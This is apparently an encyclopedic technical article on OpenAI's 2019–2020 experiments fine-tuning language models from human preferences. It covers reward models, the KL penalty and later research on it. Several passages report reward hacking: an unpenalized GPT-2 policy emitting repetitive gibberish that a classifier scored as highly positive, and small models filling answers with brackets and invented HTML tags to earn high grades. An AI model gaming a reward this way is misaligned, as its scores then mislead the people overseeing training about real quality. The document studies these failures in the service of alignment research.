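# OpenAI's 2019 and 2020 experiments in fine-tuning language models from human preferences

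## Background: learning a reward from human choices

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its output. People look at several outputs and choose the best, a second network learns to predict their choices, and the system then learns to produce outputs that the second network scores highly. OpenAI applied the method to large language models in two projects. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained models to continue stories in a given style and to summarize text. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) worked only on summarization, using larger models and a different way of collecting judgments.

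OpenAI later used the method to train InstructGPT, its 2022 instruction-following model, and then ChatGPT. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) credits the 2019 paper with establishing many of the field's standard terms. He describes RLHF as now being one part of post-training, the set of methods that make a raw language model useful.

### Imitation and its limits

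A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next one, and the probability of a whole text is the product of these steps. For a text of three tokens, $a$, $b$ and $c$, that gives

$$P(a, b, c) = P(a) \cdot P(b \mid a) \cdot P(c \mid a, b)$$

To generate text, a program draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats. Pretraining adjusts the network on a very large body of text so that it gives higher probability to the tokens that actually came next. A pretrained model therefore continues text plausibly, which is different from doing a task. Lambert gives an example in which Llama 3.1 405B, a large pretrained model, completes a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model gives the right name, then continues with unrelated fragments of web text.

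The usual remedy is supervised fine-tuning, which further trains a pretrained model to imitate human-written examples, such as posts paired with their summaries. Stiennon and colleagues object that this objective does not distinguish serious errors from trivial ones, because an invented fact and a harmless synonym both count only as departures from the human text. The objective also pushes the model to assign probability to every example in the data, including careless ones.

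Another weakness is that the model learns to predict each word from preceding words written by humans, but when it generates text, it must continue from its own words. After one mistake, it is continuing a kind of text that was not in its training data, so errors accumulate. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, call this exposure bias.

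### Word overlap as a reward

Ranzato and colleagues proposed training on a score for the whole output instead. ROUGE, already a standard score for summaries, counts how many of the short word sequences in a human-written summary also appear in the machine's. BLEU, already standard for translation, measures overlap in a similar way. Neither is a smooth function of the network's parameters, so ordinary training cannot optimize them directly, but reinforcement learning can. It treats the language model as a policy, a rule that gives each possible output a probability, and the score as a reward. A program samples an output, computes its reward, and changes the policy so that high-reward outputs become more likely.

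The policy then improves at whatever the score measures, even if the text gets no better. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a news summarizer this way and raised one ROUGE score from 38.30 under pure imitation to 41.16. They also warned that a system can raise such a score without producing more readable summaries, and concluded that optimizing ROUGE alone "can be detrimental to the model quality", a line that Ziegler and colleagues quote.

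Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, measured how well ROUGE matches human judgments. They took 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles, each with ratings from five crowd workers, and compared the ratings with automatic scores. The correlation for ROUGE was about 0.3, and only about 40% of the summaries that ROUGE scored as good were also good by the human ratings. ROUGE is much better at ranking whole systems, because its errors average out over many documents, but reinforcement learning uses its less reliable scores for individual summaries.

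### Learning the reward from people

When only people can judge a task, their opinion is the natural reward, but reinforcement learning needs far more samples than people can read. OpenAI's main 2019 runs used two million outputs each. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had shown a way around this problem with simulated robots and Atari games. People watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one. A network learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the reward.

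With 700 human comparisons per task, the method came close to training on the true reward in eight simulated robotics tasks. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. The method also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do repeated backflips, a task with no true reward to copy, using 900 comparisons that took less than an hour of human time. The timing of the comparisons mattered too. When all of them came from the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to very long volleys. In a follow-up paper, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues gave the agent human demonstrations at the start and added comparisons during training.

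Böhm and colleagues applied a learned reward to summarization in the same month that the first OpenAI paper appeared. Their reward network, fitted to the 2,500 rated summaries, had a correlation of about 0.53 with human ratings. They then trained one summarizer on this reward and an otherwise similar one on ROUGE. On a scale from 1 to 3, raters gave the first an average of 2.20 and the second 1.75. The test used only 20 articles and three raters, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Ziegler and colleagues wanted to try the idea at a larger scale, on more tasks, and with a large pretrained model as both the policy and the reward model.

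### The training loop

The policy starts as a copy of a reference model, which stays frozen while the policy is trained. In most of the 2019 runs, the reference model was a pretrained model; for the story tasks, it had some further training on the text of books. In 2020, it was a model fine-tuned on summaries with supervised learning.

The first step is to collect comparisons. A program draws a prompt, such as a Reddit post, and samples two or more outputs. A paid worker, called a labeler, picks the best one. In 2019 labelers chose among four outputs, so that they compared more options for each prompt they read. In 2020 they chose between two.

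Ziegler and colleagues tried ratings from 1 to 10 before settling on choices between samples. A rating carries more information in principle, but two good labelers used the scale differently, ratings could bunch around values such as 7 and 8, and a labeler's standard drifted as the policy's samples changed. Choices avoid most of these problems.

The next step is to train a reward model, a network that learns from the human choices to give each output a score. Because judging a text requires some grasp of language, the reward model starts as a copy of a language model, with a new final layer that produces a single number. This number scores the complete output, not individual words.

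The third step raises that score with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. The policy writes an output, the reward model scores it, and PPO updates the policy, so no labeler needs to judge these samples. Because the reward model scores only the finished output, it is hard to know which tokens raised or lowered the score. PPO therefore uses a value function, a network that predicts from the text so far how much reward is still to come. PPO makes tokens more probable when they lead to more reward than predicted and less probable when they lead to less. Subtracting the prediction from the reward removes much of the noise in the updates. Stiennon and colleagues used a separate network for the value function because, if it shared parameters with the policy, its updates could damage the policy early in training.

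In both projects, the reward also included a KL penalty that grew as the policy moved away from the reference model. The loop then repeated, with labelers judging samples from newer policies and the researchers refitting the reward model to all the comparisons so far. This mostly happened during policy training in 2019, and in large batches between training runs in 2020.

### From choices to scores

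Nobody in this process assigns a score to a text. The scores come out of a statistical model of how people choose. For prompt $x$ and samples $y_0$ to $y_3$, the 2019 reward model $r$ predicts that a labeler will pick sample $b$ with probability

$$P(b) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{3} e^{r(x,y_i)}}$$

This is the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training minimizes the average of $-\log P(b)$ over the choices that labelers made. Ziegler and colleagues print this loss without the minus sign, and minimizing it as printed would lower the probability of the sample that people preferred. The omission is evidently a typo, since the corresponding formulas of 2017 and 2020 both have the sign.

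With only two samples, the softmax reduces to the logistic function of the difference between their scores, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The 2020 loss has this form:

$$\text{loss}(r) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big)\right]$$

Statisticians call the two-way version the Bradley–Terry model. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo ratings of chess players, in which the gap between two ratings gives the chance that one player beats the other.

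Suppose the reward model scores one summary 1 point above another. The predicted chance that a labeler prefers the first is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. If the labeler chooses the higher-scored summary, the loss on that comparison is $-\log 0.73$, about 0.31. If the labeler chooses the other, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the two scores together much harder than it would have pushed them apart, because the model gave that choice a lower probability. When labelers choose among four samples, one that scores 1 point above three others with equal scores has a predicted chance of about 48%, compared with 25% if the choice were random.

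These formulas depend only on the differences between scores for the same prompt. Adding 10 points to every score would not change any prediction, so the zero point can be chosen freely. Ziegler and colleagues shifted and rescaled the scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 on samples from the reference model. Stiennon and colleagues set the average score of the human-written summaries to 0.

The formulas also assume that choices become almost certain as the gap in reward grows. Real labelers sometimes make mistakes even in clear cases, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a labeler would answer at random. Neither of the later losses includes this allowance.

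### The two projects

OpenAI's 2019 post *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences*, which accompanied the first paper, presented all the tasks as text completion, in which the model continues a given text. The prompts came from three existing datasets.

The policy received an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens from BookCorpus, a collection of book text, and wrote 24 more tokens. Labelers chose the most positive continuation in one task and the most vividly descriptive in the other.

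The TL;DR dataset, named for "too long; didn't read", contains about three million Reddit posts, each summarized by the person who wrote it. Stiennon and colleagues filtered it to 123,169 posts, keeping only summaries of 24 to 48 tokens so that length would have less influence on judgments of quality. About two thirds of the remaining posts were about relationships.

The CNN/Daily Mail dataset pairs news articles with short summaries, taken from the "highlights" that the news sites published with them. The version that Paulus and colleagues used has 287,113 training articles.

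| | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | GPT-2, 774 million parameters | GPT-3-style models, 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters |
| Tasks | Story continuation in two styles; summarization | Summarization |
| Datasets | BookCorpus, TL;DR, CNN/Daily Mail | Filtered TL;DR; CNN/Daily Mail to test transfer to news |
| One comparison | Best of four samples | Better of two summaries |
| Comparisons for the main models | 5,000 per style; 60,000 per summarization dataset | 64,832 |

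The label counts in the last row use different units. Each 2019 label picks the best of four samples, so it ranks one sample above three others, while each 2020 label compares only two. The projects also used the human-written summaries differently. The main 2019 summarizers trained on the posts and articles without the summaries that came with them. The 2020 project used those summaries as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and labelers compared many of them with the models' own.

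## The simulated-labeler experiment and the KL penalty

Ziegler and colleagues first ran the training loop without human labelers. When people supply the comparisons, the true reward is unknown, so a poor result could come from the labels, the reward model or the reinforcement learning. For this test they chose the true reward themselves. They trained a small classifier to tell positive Amazon product reviews from negative ones, and used it to score story continuations. The score is the log odds that a text is positive, so 0 means a 50% probability and 8 means 99.97%.

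A simulated labeler compared samples and always picked the one that a classifier scored highest. The policy was a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, much smaller than the one in the main runs, and it wrote 24 tokens after each book excerpt. PPO used the classifier's score directly in some runs, and in the others it used a reward model that learned the score from a limited number of simulated choices.

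With 20,000 to 60,000 choices, the policy scored nearly as high as it did with direct access to the classifier. Early in training, the reward model sometimes even sped up learning, as Christiano and colleagues had seen in 2017. But the simulated labeler was a favorable case because it never made a mistake or changed its standard. The result shows that a language model can learn a preference from choices alone, though it gives little idea of how many comparisons a task with human labelers needs.

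### Training without a penalty

All of those runs kept the policy close to the reference model. To show why, Ziegler and colleagues also trained a policy on the classifier's score without this constraint. They gave it three unrelated excerpts, about a woman in love, an argument over clothes and an exploded aircraft. It continued all three with the same string, which includes the words "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The average score was about 8, which means the classifier was almost certain the text was positive.

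They then tried an entropy bonus, which is common in reinforcement learning and rewards a policy for spreading its probability over many outputs. The target was 30 nats of entropy per continuation (a nat is the unit of entropy under natural logarithms), or 1.25 per token. At that level, each token is about as uncertain as an even choice among three or four options. The outputs now differed from each other but were still gibberish, with stray names such as Liam and Chloe and the repeated phrase "Love this ride instantly". The average score was again about 8.

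The classifier was the true reward and gave these strings high scores, so the problem was not a badly fitted reward model. The classifier had been trained to separate good reviews from bad ones, which never required it to separate text from nonsense. The reference model provides the missing measure of what ordinary text looks like, which making the policy more random could not do.

### The modified reward

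Ziegler and colleagues therefore trained the policy $\pi$ on a modified reward $R$, which subtracts a penalty from the reward model's score $r$:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the output, $\rho$ is the reference model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy and the reference model give an output the same probability, the logarithm is 0, so there is no penalty. If the policy gives the output a higher probability than the reference model does, the penalty is positive.

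The logarithm turns the product of token probabilities into a sum, so a program can apply the penalty one token at a time. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.30 and the reference model gives it 0.10, the log ratio is $\log 3$, about 1.10, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty is 0.11. A token that the policy has made less probable gets a small bonus instead. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the penalty is applied at each token and the reward model's score is added only at the end. The token penalties add up to a penalty on the whole text as long as the algorithm does not discount later rewards, a condition that *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) makes explicit. The 2019 runs used no discounting.

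The log ratio, averaged over the texts that the policy writes, is the KL divergence from the reference model. The main simulated runs had a target of 8 nats, at which a typical continuation is about $e^8$, or 3,000, times as probable under the policy as under the reference model.

Ziegler and colleagues give three reasons for the penalty. One is that it acts as an entropy bonus, which becomes visible when the divergence is split in two:

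$$-\text{KL}(\pi,\rho) = H(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \rho(y \mid x)\right]$$

The term $H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the policy, and the other term rewards outputs to which the reference model assigns high probability. The second gibberish run had in effect kept the entropy term and dropped the other.

The penalty also keeps the policy in the range where the reward model is valid. A reward model learns from labeled samples, so its scores for very different text are extrapolations. In 2020, OpenAI tested whether a penalty is enough to stop a policy from exploiting those scores.

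The remaining reason applies only to the story tasks. Labelers there judged only the style of a continuation, and Ziegler and colleagues relied on the penalty to keep it coherent and on topic. The penalty therefore helped define the task, and changing $\beta$ would have changed the kind of text the model was meant to produce.

### Where the idea came from

The idea was not new in 2019, and Ziegler and colleagues credit two earlier papers. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, started from a network that had learned to predict the next note of a melody. Its tunes wandered and had no theme. Rules of music theory could serve as a reward, but nobody would trust a handful of rules to define good music, and ordinary reinforcement learning would overwrite what the network had learned from real melodies. They therefore kept a frozen copy of the network and maximized

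$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]}{c} - \text{KL}(\pi,\rho)$$

Multiplying by the constant $c$ gives the 2019 objective, with $c$ in place of $\beta$. Listeners found the resulting melodies significantly more pleasing than the original network's, and the same method produced a higher share of valid molecules when the network generated chemical formulas as strings. Jaques and colleagues took the objective from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximizes reward while staying close to a prior policy. They also tried a variant that rewards only the log-probability under the frozen network and leaves out the entropy term. Its optimal policy always makes the same choice in the same situation, which makes it poorly suited to composing music.

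The second paper, *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019), applied the penalty to chatbots. The researchers had recorded people's conversations with more than 40 dialog models and computed rewards from signs such as the sentiment of a person's replies and the length of the conversation. The new policy had to learn from this fixed record without trying anything out on people, so it risked overvaluing replies that the record did not cover. The penalty steered it towards replies that the record covered. This reason for the penalty is close to the argument about the range of the reward model.

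Both projects used variants of Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each possible token, and neither fitted a reward model to comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues combined the KL penalty with PPO, a large pretrained language model and a reward learned from human choices.

### The best possible policy

The penalized objective has an exact solution. For one prompt, the quantity to maximize is

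$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)}\right]$$

Define a new distribution by multiplying each reference probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and dividing by the total $Z$, so that the probabilities add up to 1:

$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y) = \frac{\rho(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \rho(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Solving this for $r(y)$ and substituting the result turns the objective into

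$$\beta \log Z - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\text{opt}})$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is 0 only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is $\pi_{\text{opt}}$.

As an example, take a prompt with only three possible continuations.

| | Reference model | Reward | Best policy, β = 2 | Best policy, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
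| Continuation A | 0.90 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.16 |
| Continuation B | 0.09 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Continuation C | 0.01 | 3 | 0.04 | 0.72 |
| Average reward | 0.12 | | 0.26 | 2.28 |
| KL divergence from reference (nats) | 0 | | 0.04 | 2.84 |

With $\beta = 2$, the policy still nearly always writes A. With $\beta = 0.5$, it usually writes C, which the reference model would produce once in a hundred samples. As the penalty weakens, B's probability rises at first, then falls as C's grows. The weaker penalty is the right choice if C is really better, but if the reward model gave C a 3 by mistake, the policy will usually write an overrated sample.

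The formula reweights the probabilities that the reference model already assigns. A text with zero probability under the reference model would keep zero probability whatever its reward, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. In practice, language models give every token at least a tiny probability, so a very improbable text needs a very large reward to become likely. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a 2023 method, rearranges the same formula to express the reward through the ratio of $\pi$ to $\rho$, and can then fit the policy to comparisons without a separate reward model.

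Dividing the probabilities of two texts removes $Z$:

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{opt}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{opt}}(y_2)} = \frac{\rho(y_1)}{\rho(y_2)}\, e^{(r(y_1)-r(y_2))/\beta}$$

Because of the exponent, small values of $\beta$ have a larger effect than they appear to. For the Reddit summaries, Ziegler and colleagues fixed $\beta$ at 0.03, with rewards scaled to a variance of 1 on the reference model's samples. A reward gain of one standard deviation would then offset a loss of 33 nats of log-probability. If two summaries were equally likely under the reference model, that gain would make the higher-reward one more than $10^{14}$ times as probable as the other. For news summaries, they used a $\beta$ of 0.1, which makes the factor about 22,000.

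### How far training got

PPO moves towards this optimum but may not reach it. Ziegler and colleagues knew the true reward in the simulated experiment, so they could estimate the best attainable reward at each distance from the reference model by drawing many continuations from that model and reweighting them by $e^{r/\beta}$. After two million episodes, the number used in the main experiments, the trained policies were well short of the estimated optimum, but longer training closed most of the gap.

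The estimate works only at moderate distances. At larger distances, the best continuations are so rare under the reference model that finding them would take too many samples. The trained policies kept gaining reward at these distances, and their text became less natural.

Training length and chance both affected where a run ended up, so the same $\beta$ could lead to quite different divergences with different random seeds. That made the runs hard to compare. For some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore chose a target divergence and let a controller adjust $\beta$ during training:

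$$e_t = \text{clip}\left(\frac{\text{KL}(\pi_t,\rho) - \text{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\text{KL}_{\text{target}}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\, e_t)$$

The clip function replaces values outside the stated range with the nearest limit. Suppose the target is 10 nats, the current divergence is 11 and $\beta$ is 0.100. The relative error $e_t$ is 0.1, so $\beta$ rises by 1% to 0.101. At 15 nats the error would be 0.5, but clipping reduces it to 0.2, so $\beta$ rises to 0.102. $\beta$ can therefore change by at most 2% per step, and it needs at least 35 steps to double.

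The story tasks used the controller, with targets of 10 nats for positive text and 6 for descriptive text, while the summarizers used fixed coefficients. Later researchers have mostly used fixed coefficients too, and found a value by trial. For example, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues compared fixed coefficients from 0.05 to 1 in *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025). A fixed coefficient is simpler, but researchers have to measure the final divergence afterwards.

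### When the penalty is worth keeping

Much of the recent work on the penalty concerns reasoning models, which write out many steps before they answer. In mathematics, a program that compares the final answer with the correct one can replace the learned reward model. The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which resembles PPO but has no value function. Instead, it samples several answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average.

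*DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source training system for such models, drops the penalty. The paper argues that a model has to move far from its starting point to learn long reasoning, so there is no reason to hold it back. The system also uses a rule-based reward, so one of the 2019 reasons for the penalty, the reward model's limited range, does not apply. Training with a penalty also requires keeping a second model in memory to compute the reference probabilities. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), on a model for science and mathematics problems, removes the penalty because the two models would not fit together on two GPUs.

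Other results are less favorable to removing the penalty. *APO* (2025) compares training with and without it in models that handle images as well as text. Without the penalty, the model learned faster and did better on mathematical problems at most stages of training, but it did consistently worse on general benchmarks and training was less stable. The paper's explanation is that the model forgot earlier knowledge as it moved away from the reference. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a large open-weight model, treats the penalty's strength as a setting to adjust for each domain, and finds that a weak penalty or none can work better in mathematics.

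Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared three kinds of reward by training small Qwen 2.5 models. In the first setting, a reward model scored answers to general instructions. In the second, a program checked answers to school mathematics problems, and in the third, another small language model graded the mathematics answers from 1 to 5. The first three rows below give the percentage of answers that a judge preferred to reference answers, and the other rows give the percentage of correct answers.

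| Source of the reward | Parameters | Before RL | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 0.5 billion | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| Reward model | 1.5 billion | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| Reward model | 3 billion | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| Program | 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Program | 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
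| Language model as grader | 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Language model as grader | 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

The penalty helped whenever the reward came from a model but not when it came from a program, as one would expect from the 2019 argument about the reward model's range. The effect was most striking for the larger model with a language model as grader. Without a penalty, its accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. In this setting, Ackermann and colleagues saw outputs fill up with brackets and invented HTML tags that earned high grades, much like the gibberish of 2019. The models were small, though, and the penalty's effect on the smaller one in this setting was not much larger than the variation between runs.

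The last column shows gradient regularization, the replacement that Ackermann and colleagues propose. It uses no reference model and discourages the policy from settling where a small change in its parameters would change the reward sharply. They reason that true quality should vary smoothly, so a narrow peak in the reward is more likely to be an error. They acknowledge that the method does not help when the reward is wrong over a wide region.

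### Moving the reference model

A fixed reference model becomes less useful as training gets longer. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps the KL penalty because it stabilizes training and preserves entropy, but the penalty eventually starts to dominate the objective, and the policy almost stops changing. The paper therefore periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the policy. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) instead updates the reference gradually by using a moving average of the policy.

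Such resets loosen the KL penalty by an amount that follows from the formula for the best policy. If each round of training reached the optimum, it would multiply the probabilities by another $e^{r/\beta}$, so $i$ rounds would give the same result as one round with the coefficient $\beta/i$. Using a lower coefficient from the start should then work just as well.

Ackermann and colleagues tested this on Reddit summaries, the task OpenAI had used, with a large reward model as the judge in place of humans. Resets raised a one-billion-parameter model's win rate against the reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no fixed KL coefficient did as well. Resets also helped the largest of the four models, which had 2.8 billion parameters (from 68.5% to 76.4%), but made no real difference for a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion (82.0% with resets and 82.5% without). Ackermann and colleagues conclude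 that resets change the path of training as well as its endpoint, by leading the policy to flatter regions where the reward model is more accurate.

### Whether the penalty preserves variety

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a short proof related to the claim that the penalty acts as an entropy bonus. It argues that the penalty prevents collapse because, if the reference model gives every output a nonzero probability, so does the best policy. The proof is correct but establishes very little, since those probabilities can be extremely small. In the example with three continuations, a coefficient of 0.1 would leave A with a probability of about one in a hundred billion.

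GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue on these grounds that the objective itself causes the loss of variety. It turns differences in reward into exponential differences in probability, so with a small KL coefficient (they use 0.001 as an illustration), one answer gets nearly all the probability. When two answers get the same reward, as when a program marks both correct, their relative probabilities stay as they were in the reference model, whatever the coefficient. A rare correct answer therefore stays rare compared with a common one. The researchers propose raising the reward for good answers that are improbable under the reference model, which in their tests increased variety without lowering quality.

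*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the reward term causes the collapse, because maximizing average reward moves all the probability onto the best outcome. On this account, the penalty only counteracts that effect, which is why it needs careful tuning. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, so that the penalty only has to keep the policy near the reference model. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) instead proposes replacing the KL divergence with other measures of distance. It starts from the common finding that training improves reasoning models' accuracy on a single attempt but often lowers their chance of solving a problem in several attempts.

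These arguments matter less for the 2019 work than they may seem to. A summarizer has to produce only one good summary for each post, so a policy that puts most of its probability on a few outputs does no harm if the reward is right. Losing variety matters more for stories, or for problems where a model makes many attempts.

### Estimating the divergence

An exact KL divergence would require a sum over every possible text, so programs estimate it from samples. The 2019 reward uses the plain log ratio, which later papers call K1. For a sampled token to which the policy gives probability $\pi$ and the reference model $\rho$, the two most common estimators are

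$$\text{K1} = \log\frac{\pi}{\rho}, \qquad \text{K3} = \frac{\rho}{\pi} - 1 - \log\frac{\rho}{\pi}$$

Both estimates are correct on average. K3 is never negative and usually varies less between samples, which made it popular. The original loop subtracts the estimate from the reward. GRPO popularized putting the estimate directly into the loss and differentiating it.

*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) explains why the second arrangement can go wrong. Changing the policy changes both the estimate for a given text and how often the policy produces that text. Differentiating the estimate captures only the first effect. For K1, this leaves a gradient that averages to zero, so the term adds noise without restraining the policy. For K3, it leaves the gradient of the KL divergence with the two models swapped, which also pulls the policy towards the reference model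 but leads to a different final policy when combined with a reward.

Shah and colleagues tried all four combinations on models with seven and eight billion parameters that were learning mathematics.

| Estimator | Subtracted from the reward | Added to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| K1 | Correct gradient; stable | Zero average gradient; often unstable |
| K3 | Wrong gradient; collapse | Wrong gradient; stable |

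K1 in the reward, the form that Ziegler and colleagues used in 2019, did better than the other stable combination. With a coefficient of 0.05, it gave Qwen2.5-7B an average relative advantage of 6% on mathematics and 19% on university-level science questions outside the training task. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the averages were 16% and 4%. In both stable forms, a smaller coefficient gave higher scores. The penalty was more useful when the samples came from policies several updates old, as happens in large systems that generate text and train at the same time. Training was then sometimes unstable without a penalty, and either stable form steadied it.

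*DeepSeek-V3.2* keeps K3 in the loss but multiplies the estimate by the ratio between the token's probability under the current policy and its probability under the older policy that produced the sample, which makes the gradient unbiased. Without this correction, if the policy gives a sampled token a probability of 0.001 and the reference model gives it 0.1, the gradient pushes that token back up with a weight of 99, whereas the log ratio would give a weight of 4.6. *DeepSeek-V3.2* attributes noisy updates and unstable training to such tokens.

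## Story continuation with 5,000 human comparisons, and the run with a reversed reward

Ziegler and colleagues next replaced the simulated labeler with people. They trained the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 on the two story tasks, positive text and vivid physical description, and the reward came only from human choices.

### The labeling task

Workers hired through Scale AI, a data-labeling company, made the choices. Their instructions for the sentiment task were to consider the moods of the characters and the narrator, and the mood implied by events and descriptions. They were to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative and never choose it, even if its attitude was positive. For the descriptiveness task, they judged how many physical details a continuation contained and how vivid these were, and ignored details about abstract facts. They also studied about 50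 comparisons made by the researchers, so the written instructions do not define the tasks completely.

Text that breaks off mid-sentence is awkward to judge, so Ziegler and colleagues used excerpts that started and ended with a period, and wanted the continuations to end with one too. A period is only a rough sign that a sentence has ended, but a program can easily check for it. When sampling continuations for labelers, the program discarded any without a period between tokens 16 and 24, and cut the others off at that period. During reinforcement learning, a continuation without such a period received a fixed reward of −1, which, given how the scores were scaled, was one standard deviation below the average.

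The researchers also lowered the sampling temperature to 0.7. A language model computes a number called a logit for each possible next token, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Dividing the logits by 0.7 widens the gaps between them, so a token that was twice as probable as another becomes 2.7 times as probable. Ziegler and colleagues built this division into the reference model, so the KL penalty measured how far the policy diverged from the sharper distribution.

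### Results

The reward model trained on each label only once, to avoid overfitting. With batches of eight, the 5,000 labels gave 625 updates. The policy then trained with KL targets of 10 nats for sentiment and 6 nats for descriptiveness.

The main models used original-model-only labeling, in which labelers judged only samples from the reference model, before policy training began. In the alternative, live labeling, labelers compare samples from the policy as it trains.

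To compare two models, Ziegler and colleagues drew 1,024 excerpts from the test set and had each model write two continuations of each. Three labelers each picked the best of the four, and the model that most of them favored won the excerpt. The table gives the percentage of excerpts won by the model trained with 5,000 labels, all collected on continuations from the original model.

| Opponent | Sentiment | Descriptiveness |
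|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 88 | 86 |
| Model trained on the review classifier | 77 | – |
| 20,000 original-model-only labels | 48 | 47 |
| 5,000 live labels | 50 | 48 |

Majority voting makes the wins look somewhat larger than single votes would. If all excerpts were equally easy to judge and the labelers voted independently, a model that won about 78% of single votes would win 88% of the excerpts.

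The second row compares human labels with the automatic reward from the simulated experiment. That reward came from a classifier trained to recognize positive product reviews, whereas the labelers judged the mood of scenes from novels. The classifier was evidently a poor substitute for their 5,000 judgments.

Neither four times as many labels nor live labeling clearly helped. With 1,024 excerpts, the standard error of a result near 50% is about 1.6 percentage points, so none of the figures in the last two rows is clearly different from an even split. Ziegler and colleagues considered variation between training runs the largest source of variance, but they had no estimate of it and so left out error bars. One descriptiveness model, trained with 2,500 labels, did badly, which they attributed to chance in the reinforcement learning. The results make a large benefit from more labels unlikely,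 but a modest one could have gone unnoticed.

In one excerpt from the published samples, three people walk up to the counter of a police station, where a senior constable is studying some papers. The reference model continued with ordinary dialogue, such as "Hello, can I help you?" The sentiment policy's three continuations all have a police officer smiling, and in one his eyes are "twinkling as he listened to their tales". Three samples are few, but they suggest that the policy often relied on smiling characters to make its text positive.

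The descriptiveness policy continued a scene about a character named Ailia with "Kaya crouched low, her eyes wide in the moonlight." The sentence is vivid, but nobody named Kaya appears in the excerpt. The KL penalty was supposed to keep the text on topic. It kept the sentence grammatical and in the style of a novel, but a sentence can be both without continuing this particular story.

### Why so few labels may have been enough

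Ziegler and colleagues cite a 2017 finding by Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever that a network trained only to predict the text of reviews could learn to classify sentiment from very few labeled examples. Predicting how a story continues requires some representation of its mood, so a pretrained model already has most of what it needs to recognize a happy sentence. The reward model starts from a pretrained model, so the labels mainly have to show which of its existing distinctions the labelers care about.

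The same idea may explain why live labeling made no difference. The reference model writes cheerful, gloomy, vivid and plain sentences without further training, so labelers can see the relevant range in its samples. A reward model that has learned these differences from the samples can recognize them in the policy's text, as long as the policy stays fairly close to the reference model.

The experiment with a simulated labeler needed more choices, 20,000 to 60,000, but its test was harder. It measured how closely a policy could match one trained directly on the classifier's exact score. It also used a model about one sixth the size. In the human experiment, labelers only had to prefer the policy's continuations to the reference model's.

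The figure of 5,000 includes repeated answers, because Scale AI sent 5% of the questions to five different labelers. At that rate, 5,000 answers cover about 4,200 distinct questions. The figure excludes the test questions that the company used to find good workers and the answers it threw away from poor ones. Ziegler and colleagues write that this extra work can easily exceed the labeling needed for a short training run, although the same work can serve several tasks.

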